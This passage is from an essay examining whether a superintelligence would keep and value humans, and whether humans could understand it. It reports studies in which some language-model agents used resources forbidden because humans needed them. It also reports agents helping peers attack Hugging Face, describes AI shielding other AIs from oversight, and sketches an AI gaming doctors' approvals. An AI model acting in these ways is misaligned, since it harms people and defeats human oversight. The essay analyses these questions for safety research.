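A randomised trial of whole hospitals could come much closer to settling the question than another experiment with single conversations. Suppose 60 hospitals took part for five years: 20 would go without AI drafts of treatment orders, 20 would use them every day, and 20 would use them but have their doctors work without AI one day a week. Researchers would regularly insert mistakes into some draft orders, with a pharmacist ready to stop any that the doctors missed. At the hospitals without AI, they would insert similar mistakes into orders drafted by colleagues.

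If doctors with AI caught 80 of every 100 mistakes in the first year and 40 in the fifth, while doctors without it still caught 80, the doctors with AI would be losing the ability to check the system. If the hospitals with weekly practice also stayed at 80, that practice would be a simple remedy. Steady results in all three groups would count against the theory, at least for this kind of work.

Catching mistakes is only part of agency, so the researchers would also need to change what people wanted and see whether the hospital responded. For instance, some patients' councils could ask doctors to put time at home ahead of longer survival, and the treatments should then change. Each hospital using AI would also have to run without it for a month. Some disruption would be normal, as after a power cut. It would be more serious if the hospital couldn't recover its old standard even with extra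 money and staff, or if managers refused to try because they knew it couldn't.

This trial would still miss some of the pressure that drives gradual loss of control, because its hospitals would have agreed in advance to limit their use of AI and their rivals wouldn't have. Researchers could also compare regions that adopted AI early with similar regions whose laws delayed it. They could look at who still makes decisions in hospitals, insurers and government offices, and what it would cost to put people back in charge. If voters in the early regions could still demand that change and get it at a price they were willing to pay, those regions would have delegated a great deal without yet losing control.

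## Whether a superintelligence would have reasons to keep and value human observers

If people could no longer take back the decisions they had handed over, they would depend on what the system in charge wanted. Several writers think a superintelligence would want to keep people. It might be curious about them, need their cooperation, fear a greater power that sided with them, discover that harming them was wrong, or come out of training slightly fond of them.

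Each of these reasons may support less than it seems to. A museum can preserve a beetle, a zoo can keep a wolf alive, and a national park can let it roam, all without anyone caring what life is like for the animal. Similarly, a superintelligence could keep the hospital doctor alive without letting her run her own life, or let her run it without caring about her viewpoint. It could even find her viewpoint useful without caring about it, as a swindler does with a victim's.

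### What people would cost

A reason to spare people only has to outweigh the cost of sparing them, and by astronomical standards that cost is tiny. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, in what physicists call a Dyson shell, and has to decide whether to leave a gap so that Earth still gets sunlight. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *R* of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. Its share of the light is

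π*r*² / 4π*R*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that the size of the solar system gives a superintelligence no reason to leave Earth alone, as some people expect it to. He compares sparing Earth's sunlight to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't spend it on a goal he has no interest in. A system that did want people alive wouldn't need a large solar system either. Eight billion human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

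The system would give up mass as well as sunlight. As *on eating the sun* points out, the Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years, and a very advanced computer would need mass. A system that wanted to turn the Sun into computers would lose far more by leaving it alone than by leaving a gap in a shell around it. It could still light Earth with an enormous fusion lamp. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second, or about four trillionths of the Sun's mass over a billion years. But the system would have to want to build the lamp and keep Earth in place while the Sun disappeared.

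Keeping humans alive might hold a superintelligence back most at the start, when it had only Earth to build with. A reader of Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that a system in a hurry might turn the living world into computers even if it slightly valued human survival.

Perhaps people could trade with a superintelligence for the sunlight they need. Economists have known since David Ricardo that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania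 45.

But Ricardo's rule assumes that both countries continue to exist, so it doesn't rebut MIRI's point that trade protects the weaker party only until the stronger one can gain more by force. To be worth keeping as trading partners, people would have to use their sunlight to make something that the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same sunlight, which seems unlikely.

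### Whether people would be worth studying

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued since 2023 that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are among the most interesting things in it. He may be right that people are interesting, at least for a while. As far as anyone knows, Earth has the only civilisation within reach, and a superintelligence couldn't work out human history from physics alone.

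Chakrabarti (2025) develops this idea in an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity. The letter builds on an earlier one by the economist James Miller and others. Chakrabarti argues that a system that expects to learn much more later should avoid destroying something whose value it can't yet judge. People might also think in ways that complement the system's own, and a few of them produce ideas nobody could have expected. Finally, humanity is a real example of an evolved intelligent species, which would be useful data if the system ever met another.

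In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares object to the idea that a superintelligence would keep people because they interest it. It might learn about the world without anything like human curiosity, just as chess programs win without feeling determined to win. If it did value interesting things, it could probably make something more interesting, including other minds to study, from the matter and energy that people need. And if people were the most fascinating thing it could imagine, it might make them live in whatever conditions it found most fascinating.

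The first objection is weaker than the others, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather information. But a system that wants information only as a means will stop spending resources on it once it has enough. Suppose the first century of watching humanity is worth as much to a superintelligence as a century of the Sun's entire output, and each later century is worth half as much as the one before. After 32 centuries, watching people would be worth less to it than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Musk could answer that people keep doing new things, so the value of watching them needn't fall so steadily, but even a huge initial value doesn't guarantee humanity a long future.

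Curiosity might lead a superintelligence to leave people free, since it would learn little about how they normally live by confining them, just as a biologist learns little about how wolves live from a wolf in a cage. But curiosity could also lead it to experiment on people. If it wanted to know how people behave in a famine, it could wait for one or cause one, and causing one would give it better data. It could also study what pain is like for people without minding that they were in pain.

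A superintelligence might not need living people. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that cared about its own history might preserve human brains, or record how people's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know where people go on living, the system keeps such records and sells a copy to aliens, who run digital people for their own purposes. They don't consider this a happy ending. The same objection applies to Chakrabarti's point about keeping options open, because a sufficiently detailed record would preserve most of the options without the people.

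Simulated people would serve many research purposes better than living ones. A superintelligence could show the same simulated doctor the same frail patient ten thousand times, changing one detail each time. If the simulation only predicts what she would do and has no experiences, running it harms nobody. According to integrated information theory, even a perfect simulation on ordinary digital hardware would have no experiences. It would supply information, but it couldn't replace the doctor for a system that wanted the world to contain observers.

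If the simulated doctor does have experiences, she matters for the same reasons the original does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they care about minds whether they run on neurons or transistors. The system would then owe her roughly what researchers owe a human volunteer, including protection from needless suffering and a way to leave. It couldn't get her consent in advance, since she wouldn't exist until the experiment began. And if each run ended by erasing her, it would arguably have killed ten thousand people to learn about one. It could avoid the worst of this by saving each doctor and letting her life continue afterwards, but simulation would then take much more computing power.

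A parable by Soares in the same essay shows what could happen if a system valued human-like behaviour but not viewpoints. The system kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures dance and say things that never quite repeat. Neither the puppets nor the system experiences anything, so the shows have no audience, though they should satisfy someone who values complexity.

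### Whether ignoring people would backfire

A superintelligence might need to take people seriously to achieve its own goals. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call a system solipsistic if its developers build it as though the rest of the world didn't react to it. They think most AI research works this way, because developers train systems on fixed data and score them on fixed tests.

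Researchers often describe such a world as a Markov decision process. When the world is in state *s* and the system takes action *a*, *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′. The system looks for the policy π, or rule for choosing actions, that will earn it the most reward over time. *P* is the same whichever policy it chooses, just as the walls of a maze stay put however cleverly a mouse runs through it. In a Markov game, by contrast, other players see what the system does and change their own behaviour. The probabilities it faces now depend on its policy:

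*P*π(*s*′|*s*, *a*) ≠ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*).

No policy is simply the best one any more, because how well each does depends on what the other players do.

Trivedi and colleagues imagine three rival AI booking systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom reservations, so that their users can always get a table. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. Every system does its job well by its own measure, but hundreds of people can't get dinner even though restaurants that claim to be full have empty tables.

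They also show mathematically how a system can do worse by exploiting what it has learned more aggressively. Let *J* be its success in the real world, θ how hard it exploits a pattern, and πⱼ the behaviour of another player *j*. Then

d*J*/dθ = ∂*J*/∂θ + Σ (∂*J*/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ).

The first term is what the system gains if nobody reacts, and the sum is the effect of everybody's reactions. For example, suppose a hospital's AI has learned that doctors rarely question treatment orders marked "urgent". Each time it marks another 1% of its orders urgent, it gains 3 approvals a week if the doctors behave as before. But the doctors notice, check 10 more orders a week and reject half of those. The system loses 5 approvals as a result, which leaves it with 2 fewer a week than if it had not marked the extra orders urgent.

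This result assumes that the other players respond as well as they can and that their responses hurt the system. Either assumption could fail for a superintelligence. Someone who doesn't understand what a system is doing can't work out the best response to it, just as a beginner can't work out the best moves against a chess program. And if the system has foreseen the responses, it can choose a policy that benefits from them.

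Trivedi and colleagues reply that more capability won't solve the problem. There are no past data on how people respond to a system unlike any before it. People also react to predictions about themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to calculate. A system that models people who are also modelling it has to stop after some number of rounds. Decades of improving models haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts of financial markets, because traders act on the forecasts and make them wrong.

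Markets are a poor guide to this case, since traders compete with others who are about as clever as they are. People's reactions to a forecast also don't always make it wrong. Suppose people see less need to vote when they expect others to, so that if a newspaper predicts a turnout of *x*%, actual turnout will be (80 − *x*/2)%. A forecast of 60% would produce a turnout of 50%, but a forecast of 53.3% would come true. A superintelligence could also keep its forecasts secret. It might not have to look far ahead either, because Trivedi and colleagues themselves observe that an AI system can change its policy in days while laws and customs take months or years. A system that watched people and adjusted every night could correct many of its mistakes before they became serious.

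The lack of past data is harder to overcome. Even a brilliant newcomer has to learn some things about a society by living in it, so a superintelligence could make serious mistakes in its first months. The argument is also much stronger when the other players are superintelligences. But it weakens as the gap between the system and everyone else grows, and Trivedi and colleagues don't fully deny this. Their extreme case is a system that can foresee everything except how the world will respond to its arrival, so by definition it lacks the foresight that would help it most. They want researchers to change how they build AI.

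If people's reactions do hurt a superintelligence, it can adapt to them or prevent them. It could make people more predictable, lock them up or kill them, which would make its world more like the mouse's maze. The argument therefore supports human freedom only while the system needs something from people that it can't get by force.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even if a system could predict everyone perfectly, an open society wouldn't accept its decisions unless the people affected could challenge them, and that people resist or withdraw from arrangements they think are illegitimate. This gives people a good reason to refuse such a system, but it gives the system a reason to include them only if their resistance would hinder it. The system could also treat people as players without caring about them, just as a good poker player studies her opponents closely to win their money.

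### Whether someone else might be watching

A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from people might still worry about something more powerful than itself. Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. It might consist of distant civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever is running the simulation we may be living in. Bostrom thinks a host is likely partly because it could exist in so many ways. For instance, an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

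The members of such a host might have agreed on norms, as countries have agreed on the Geneva Conventions. They wouldn't need to meet, because each could predict what the others would do and adjust its own conduct to fit. A new superintelligence might then follow the norms out of self-interest or because it thought it should. Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognise both kinds of reason. They would probably act on the self-interested reasons, but would act on the moral ones only if they already cared about morality for its own sake.

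Chakrabarti uses similar reasoning to argue that a superintelligence would have reasons to spare people. It might be inside a test its makers designed to see whether it would kill them. A rival superintelligence that sides with people might be hiding from it. Aliens might one day learn how it treated its creators and use that to decide whether to trust it. It also can't send commands to distant copies of itself faster than light, so it might want to help establish a norm against destroying one's creators in case those copies develop other goals.

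Leaving Earth its sunlight would take so little from a superintelligence that even a remote possibility could give it a reason to do so. Suppose it sees one chance in a million that a greater power would take away half its resources for killing people. The expected loss is 5 × 10⁻⁷ of everything it has, about 1,100 times the value of Earth's sunlight. But it would also have to consider the chance that the greater power would prefer people dead, or would despise waste. If that is equally likely and would lead to an equal loss, the two cancel out and the system has no reason to spare anyone.

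Breaking the tie requires a reason to think the host favours people, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does. He warns against insisting that human norms must prevail, and thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence. He suggests that it might prefer newcomers whose goals need only modest resources. Human goals seem to qualify, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The host might therefore want a new superintelligence to share human goals, but for its own benefit rather than for people's sake.

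The norm about creators is a better tie-breaker, because it would matter to any superintelligence that expected to build successors, though only if it believed its example would influence them. Among humans, how people treat their parents doesn't settle how their children will treat them.

Even if prudence did favour keeping people, it would favour keeping only what the watcher was likely to check. A few thousand people on a reserve might be enough to satisfy passing aliens, and a good archive might satisfy a trading partner. Freedom would matter only to a watcher who cared how people came to make their choices. Bostrom describes parents who could inject their child with a serum that would make the child want to take over the family farm, but who refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. A host with the same respect for autonomy might object to a superintelligence that kept people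 alive and contented by managing their wishes. There is no evidence either way about whether such a host exists.

These prudential reasons also depend on ignorance, and Bostrom notes that some of them may disappear as a civilisation learns more about its situation. A system that became certain it wasn't in a simulation would no longer need to worry about failing the test. But it might never become certain, because a good enough simulation would contain convincing evidence that the simulated world was real.

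### Whether knowledge would make it moral

Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so someone who hopes that a superintelligence would discover right and wrong has to explain why the discovery would change what it wants. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press' blog, presents this as a dispute between followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume's followers think knowledge can show people how to get what they want but shouldn't change what they want. Kant's followers think some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so the desires of rational beings will eventually converge as they learn more.

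One reader of the essay objected that Hume never denied that facts can change desires. Someone who wants to drink a glass of gin will stop wanting it if she learns that it contains petrol, but her deeper wish for a pleasant drink will remain. A superintelligence would revise desires like the one for that glass all the time. People's safety would depend on whether knowledge could also change its deepest goals, and the example gives no reason to think it could.

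The essay offers an argument that a superintelligence might have reasons to keep and value human observers. A system can be reliably friendly to people only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, or experiences that can hurt. A system that understood this would be a rational agent in Kant's sense, not merely an efficient machine. If Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents, perhaps because it had discovered a god or a purpose behind the universe.

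This wouldn't necessarily help people. A superintelligence might discover a god to whom humans were irrelevant, though humans tend to imagine one who cares about them. A system designed to be friendly could then reluctantly set people aside for a higher purpose, and its designers would have made matters worse by giving it the capacity to care about such things. Chakrabarti is more hopeful, arguing that a universal morality, if there is one, might value living things, so a system that hasn't yet found it should avoid doing anything irreversible. But this argument appeals only to a system that already wants to act morally.

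Moral reasons are the most directly connected to viewpoints, since most moral theories hold that what happens to someone matters partly because of what it is like for her. But a system could value viewpoints and still have no reason to keep human ones. If the best world is the one with the most happy experience, and the energy that keeps one person alive could run a hundred happy digital minds, the system ought to replace her. Some people accept conclusions of this kind. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if people were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

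A system would protect the people who exist now only if it thought they had a claim to go on living that it couldn't satisfy by creating somebody else. Most people believe this about themselves and their children. It may be part of the moral truth, if there is one, but philosophers haven't agreed on it.

### How little care would be enough

A superintelligence might not need to be moral. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a system with mostly alien goals could still care slightly about the creatures already around it, and that slight care could be enough to keep people alive. Let the value of the Sun's whole output to the system be 1, and let *w* be the value it places on humanity's survival for its own sake. If sunlight is the only cost, it will spare people when

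*w* > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

If *w* is one billionth, the superintelligence leaves the gap in its shell because it considers the gap worth the lost sunlight. It would close the gap if *w* were zero, even if only a thousandth as much sunlight were being lost.

This is compatible with what Yudkowsky says about Arnault, who would happily spend $77 on something he wanted. The two sides disagree about whether *w* would be zero. Yudkowsky adds that vague generosity wouldn't help. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. The system would have to care at least a little about people in particular.

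Today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so people are more familiar to them than a random recipient is to Arnault. Nesov thinks this familiarity, or partly successful training in good values, might lead a superintelligence to feel about humanity as most people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't do much for the octopuses, but they wouldn't let them die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

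One of Nesov's readers found this fragile, because people would die if a superintelligence cared slightly less about them and would get a real share of power if it cared slightly more. Another pointed out that humans have a bad record with other species and with indigenous peoples. A third replied that people spend money on endangered animals and on historic objects that are no longer useful, and that a similar fraction of a superintelligence's resources would easily keep humanity going.

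In a further reply about the animals, Nesov argues that species that die out today are mostly those that are expensive or difficult to save, while farm animals suffer because people get something out of them. A superintelligence would get nothing out of people, so it would have no reason to treat them as people treat hens. This usefully corrects the usual assumption that people would be safer if they were needed. But people could be in the way even if they were useless, and a system might also hurt them before it became powerful enough not to need them.

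A superintelligence that cared only slightly about humanity might also fail to protect the particular people alive at the time. Nesov suggests that a stingy superintelligence that urgently needed Earth's surface could clear it and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems playing the first generation of parents and neighbours. He acknowledges that this would kill everyone now living. A system that valued humanity as a species might regard that as a short interruption, but the doctor would be dead, and a new doctor with her genes would be a different observer.

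If people did survive this way, they could have the limited autonomy that Nesov describes. A superintelligence that had decided to keep them would have no reason to do it badly, so they could live well on whatever it gave them. But they might get only a single star out of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach, which is one part in 4 × 10²⁰ if each galaxy has a hundred billion stars. With so little matter, none of them could ever grow to match the minds in charge. Someone who wants to run a ward and raise a family would lose little by this, but someone who wants humanity to have a say in what becomes of the universe would lose nearly everything.

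Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to aim for much stronger care. In 2025 he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother with her baby is the only case he knows of where a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. A mother's care includes the baby's viewpoint, since she minds when it is unhappy as well as when it is ill.

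However, a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed, but it can't choose its own bedtime or stop her from moving to another country. Good parents override their children constantly, and give up control only because the children grow up. People wouldn't grow up to match a superintelligence, so it might never see a reason to give up control. Hinton's proposal therefore addresses the fear of extinction much better than the fear that a superintelligence would override people. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a maternal instinct, or how to check that the instinct would last as the system became more capable. Yudkowsky also complains that when somebody criticises this hope, people turn to the argument about the size of the solar system, and vice versa.

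### How today's models weigh people

Researchers have begun to test what AI models seem to care about. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they had models choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They then fitted a curve to each model's choices,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *U* is the value the model seems to place on *N* units of something. From two such curves one can calculate an exchange rate. If the curve for group A is 2 ln *N* and the curve for group B is 2 ln *N* + 1.4, then saving one person from group B is worth the same as saving about two from group A.

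OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also placed the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. Such preferences would be alarming in a superintelligence if they were stable, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are. When a critic reworded the questions about countries and religions, GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker. One of the researchers later reported that when models could reason before answering, they traded lives at rates much closer to one to one, and agreed that the models don't have a single scale of values that applies everywhere. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

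*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 language models as agents in a simulation where they needed resources to survive. An agent could take what the rules allowed, cooperate with others, or use a resource that humans critically needed and the rules explicitly prohibited. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the forbidden resource, and others changed their behavior with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. Adding a built-in "moral compass" significantly reduced violations and increased cooperation.

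The effect of scarcity matters to the argument about slight care, because a model that takes from people only when it is short of resources might treat them well once it has the whole Sun. But the danger would come earlier, when it had only Earth. The agents in the simulation were language models acting out a scenario, and some may have treated it as a game.

The latest of these studies, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), tested whether five AI models would show concern for another model in seven work settings. In one, a model manages a helper that receives abusive comments on its code. In another, a model has reserved just enough computer time to meet its deadline when a second model arrives and can't start its own work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the least. Results varied widely between settings.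 xAI's Grok 4.3 ranked second lowest overall but was the most willing to give up computer time.

Some of the models also behaved as though simulated or artificial subjects were owed something. When a user asked them to build experiments that put other models in impossible situations, Claude included a way for the subject to leave 29% of the time, GPT-5.5 18% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Claude also wrote the subject a message afterwards 15% of the time, explaining the experiment and thanking it. The user hadn't asked for any of these protections, which were more common when the user described the work as research on AI welfare.

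Cassel and colleagues measured only how models treat other AI systems, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would put people first or last. Three of their findings are still relevant. Claude helped more when it had to give up less to do so, as we would expect from the argument about slight care. It also showed more concern for larger models than for smaller ones. If a superintelligence had a similar bias, it might see people the way it sees very small models, though nobody has tested whether the bias extends to humans. Claude and Gemini also favoured models from their own families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

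AI systems' concern for one another could even harm people. Some researchers count confinement, surveillance and shutdown as possible harms to an AI system, but people also rely on them to keep AI under control. A system that cared about every kind of observer might protect other AI systems from the people trying to oversee them. Cassel and colleagues note that, according to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in because they were generally inclined to help their peers, although it is unclear whether they cared about one another's welfare. The researchers are equally cautious about their own results, since a model that adds an exit to an experiment may be concerned for the subject or may instead be avoiding anything that resembles harm.

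Researchers could test directly for slight care by putting a model in charge of a simulated economy that includes a human settlement, and varying the share of resources needed to maintain it from half down to one part in a billion. The largest share the model would spend would indicate how much it cared. They could then offer it alternatives that used fewer resources. A model that accepted an archive in place of the settlement would seem to value information about people. One that kept the settlers alive but took away their right to vote would seem to value their survival. One that used extra resources to find out what the settlers wanted, and then acted on it even when this didn't help the economy, would come closest to valuing their viewpoints. This test would fail if a superintelligence knew that people were watching, as would the test of whether a part has kept its will.

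## Whether a superintelligence and humans could understand each other

A superintelligence that wanted to know people's wishes would still need to be able to find them out, and if it wanted to explain its plans, people would need to be able to follow. A vet may wish she could tell a dog why it needs an injection, but she can't. Being able to explain isn't enough either, since a hospital manager who could explain a new rota in five minutes may not bother if he has little reason to.

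In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), a work of fiction written as lectures by a superintelligent computer, the American military builds a machine that turns out to have no interest in war. It lectures scientists on evolution and humanity's place in it, and has paused its own development to do so because it expects to lose intellectual contact with people once it goes further. When it later falls silent, people can't tell whether it had nothing more to say to them or could no longer communicate with them. The story isn't evidence about real machines, but the pause illustrates why a system would need a fairly strong reason to remain understandable to people if doing so held it back.

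### Seven ways to serve an ant

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what people could usefully tell a superintelligence to do, setting aside whether it would obey. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the servants. The humans have to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans would think good for ants. He assumes that nobody improves the ants' brains.

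In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters, and each kill gives them deep satisfaction. They are limited to work that ants understand, which rules out science. Ants have some grasp of bridges and predators but none of infection, so the humans never study it, and they carry on with their tasks when the colonies start dying.

The humans in the second memoir may plan for themselves, but they still get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ant colonies to spear them. Conitzer's ants couldn't have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain a farm to them afterwards. By contrast, stories about AI systems that pursue a badly chosen reward usually describe a mistake the designers could have foreseen.

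The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent such surprises. In one, they may study the world in their spare time, but their work for the ants must stay much the same, so they identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it. In another, they may only inform the ants. This works for food and sometimes for predators, but they have no way to tell an ant about a fungus. Conitzer compares this restriction to proposals for an AI that only answers questions. In the third, the humans may use everything they know, but only in actions the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

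In the sixth memoir, almost anything is allowed except changing the Ant Hill, which is sacred. Laboratories cover Mars, and the humans use one planet after another to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is. The ants are safe, but they can never live anywhere else, though they might have liked to, because moving them would mean altering the hill.

In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up talking to ants and tries to work out from their behaviour what they would want if they understood as much as humans. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Other theorists object that an ant able to understand the offer would be a very different creature, so there may be no fact about what the existing ant would want. The Council could instead maximise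 the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same difficulty if people could not gain the relevant knowledge without becoming a different kind of thinker.

Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every possibility, and he allows that some people might settle for the sixth arrangement. But his argument refutes the assumption that obedience would be enough, because an obedient superintelligence could still let people die of something they have no word for.

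Conitzer then asks why able researchers still work on methods that seem unlikely to work for the ants, and suspects that many of them have a weaker machine in mind. It might be only somewhat cleverer than people, so that they could still follow it with effort. It might instead be vastly better at a few things, a shallow but effective imitator of people, or an AI whose main danger is that it could build a better one. Conitzer finds a machine that is vastly better at a few things more realistic than one that is only somewhat cleverer overall. He thinks the existing methods may be valuable for such machines, which could be dangerous enough.

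Conitzer suggests that instructing a true superintelligence may be a "philosophy-complete" problem. Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would solve all the others. To instruct a superintelligence well, people might first have to settle every sensible question in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. If there are, people might feel safer leaving decisions to a system that is more likely than they are to discover them. Computer scientists find decent approximate answers to many problems they can't solve efficiently, and Conitzer hopes that philosophers and engineers could do the same here.

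### How far people resemble ants

The ants' trouble with the fungus is that they have no language in which anyone could explain it to them. People in 1800 couldn't have asked for antibiotics either, but someone who understood the basic idea could have taught it to a doctor of the time in an afternoon, because she had language, knew of microscopic creatures, and could ask questions.

People also don't have to understand an option fully to choose it sensibly. The frail patient of eighty doesn't know how the anaesthetic works, but he knows he wants to be at his granddaughter's wedding in June, and the doctor can tell him how each treatment would affect his chances of being there. A superintelligence could likewise propose options nobody had thought of and describe how they would affect things people already care about. This answers much of Conitzer's worry, though the patient still depends on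 the doctor to mention the effects that matter. He can ask for a second opinion, but people advised by a superintelligence could do so only if they had access to another one that wasn't working with the first.

The method also fails when an option would change what a person cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the example of someone who could become a vampire. Her friends who have done it all say that they love it and that she can't know what it is like until she tries. She can't easily rely on their recommendation, because becoming a vampire may have changed what they enjoy. Having a first child is a milder case that people somehow manage. But a superintelligence might offer many choices like whether to become a vampire, and the people deciding would be close to the position of Conitzer's ants.

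The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. With a pencil and enough paper, a person can carry out any computation a computer can, one step at a time. But a person can carry out the steps without understanding them, and the work may take too long. At one step a second, a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years. New concepts can shorten the work enormously. Long division is very hard with Roman numerals, but ten-year-olds can do it with Arabic numerals. So the practical question is whether someone could compress a superintelligence's ideas enough for a person to learn them in a lifetime.

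Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident of this. His example is quantum physics, which still seems to defy intuition a century after physicists developed it. But physicists use it to design lasers and computer chips, so the example also shows that people can reason reliably about something they can't picture.

Unlike the Council, a superintelligence built from human writing would also start with billions of descriptions of what people hope for, fear and regret, and a language to ask about the rest in. That should make it much better at judging what people would want from options similar to ones they have written about, but it would know less about what they would want from options nobody has conceived of. Its fluency in human concepts also wouldn't give people access to any concepts it had developed for itself.

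### Chess ideas that no human taught

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Any ideas it had about chess beyond the rules were therefore its own, which makes it a harder test of communication than a chatbot trained on human writing. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people.

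Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept patterns that human games didn't seem to contain and that a second neural network could learn from examples. They then collected positions that illustrated each of these patterns well. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these positions as puzzles. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried a new set.

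| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each worked through only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the puzzles were split evenly across the three stages, the fourth grandmaster went from six correct answers out of 16 to seven. The study describes no control group, so the players may have improved because they got used to the puzzles or because the later ones were easier. In PNAS, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) called the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

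The researchers deliberately discarded ideas that their second network couldn't learn, so even a larger study of this design couldn't reveal how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding. They showed that the best human players can probably learn some of what AlphaZero discovered by itself. The players in the study learned from examples, without a verbal explanation, so a grandmaster might find the right move without being able to tell a pupil why it is right.

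### Proofs that people can trust before they understand them

Mathematicians can accept a machine's conclusion without trusting the machine or following its argument. In a language called Lean, they can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a simple program to check whether every step follows from the ones before. The program doesn't need to be able to find a proof in order to check it.

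OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra found on long-standing problems, including one on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges for an existing model. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. OpenAI asks mathematicians to put the results in context and explain the ideas behind them, which a proof checker can't do.

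A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but this usually takes far less work than following the proof. Without a formal proof, people have to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in February, warns that such attempts are hard to verify without expert review.

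A superintelligence could use this method to prove to people that a claim was true, even if it was far more intelligent than they were and they had every reason to suspect it of lying. But the method works only for claims that people can state exactly. Nobody can state as a theorem whether the frail patient should have his operation, and most of what people would want to ask a superintelligence is more like that question than like a problem about spheres.

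The mathematicians who work with these systems evidently want to understand proofs as well as be certain of them. The start-up Axiom's system has sometimes gone from an open problem to a complete, checked proof in about 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, says the company aims to publish such proofs alongside versions that people can read.

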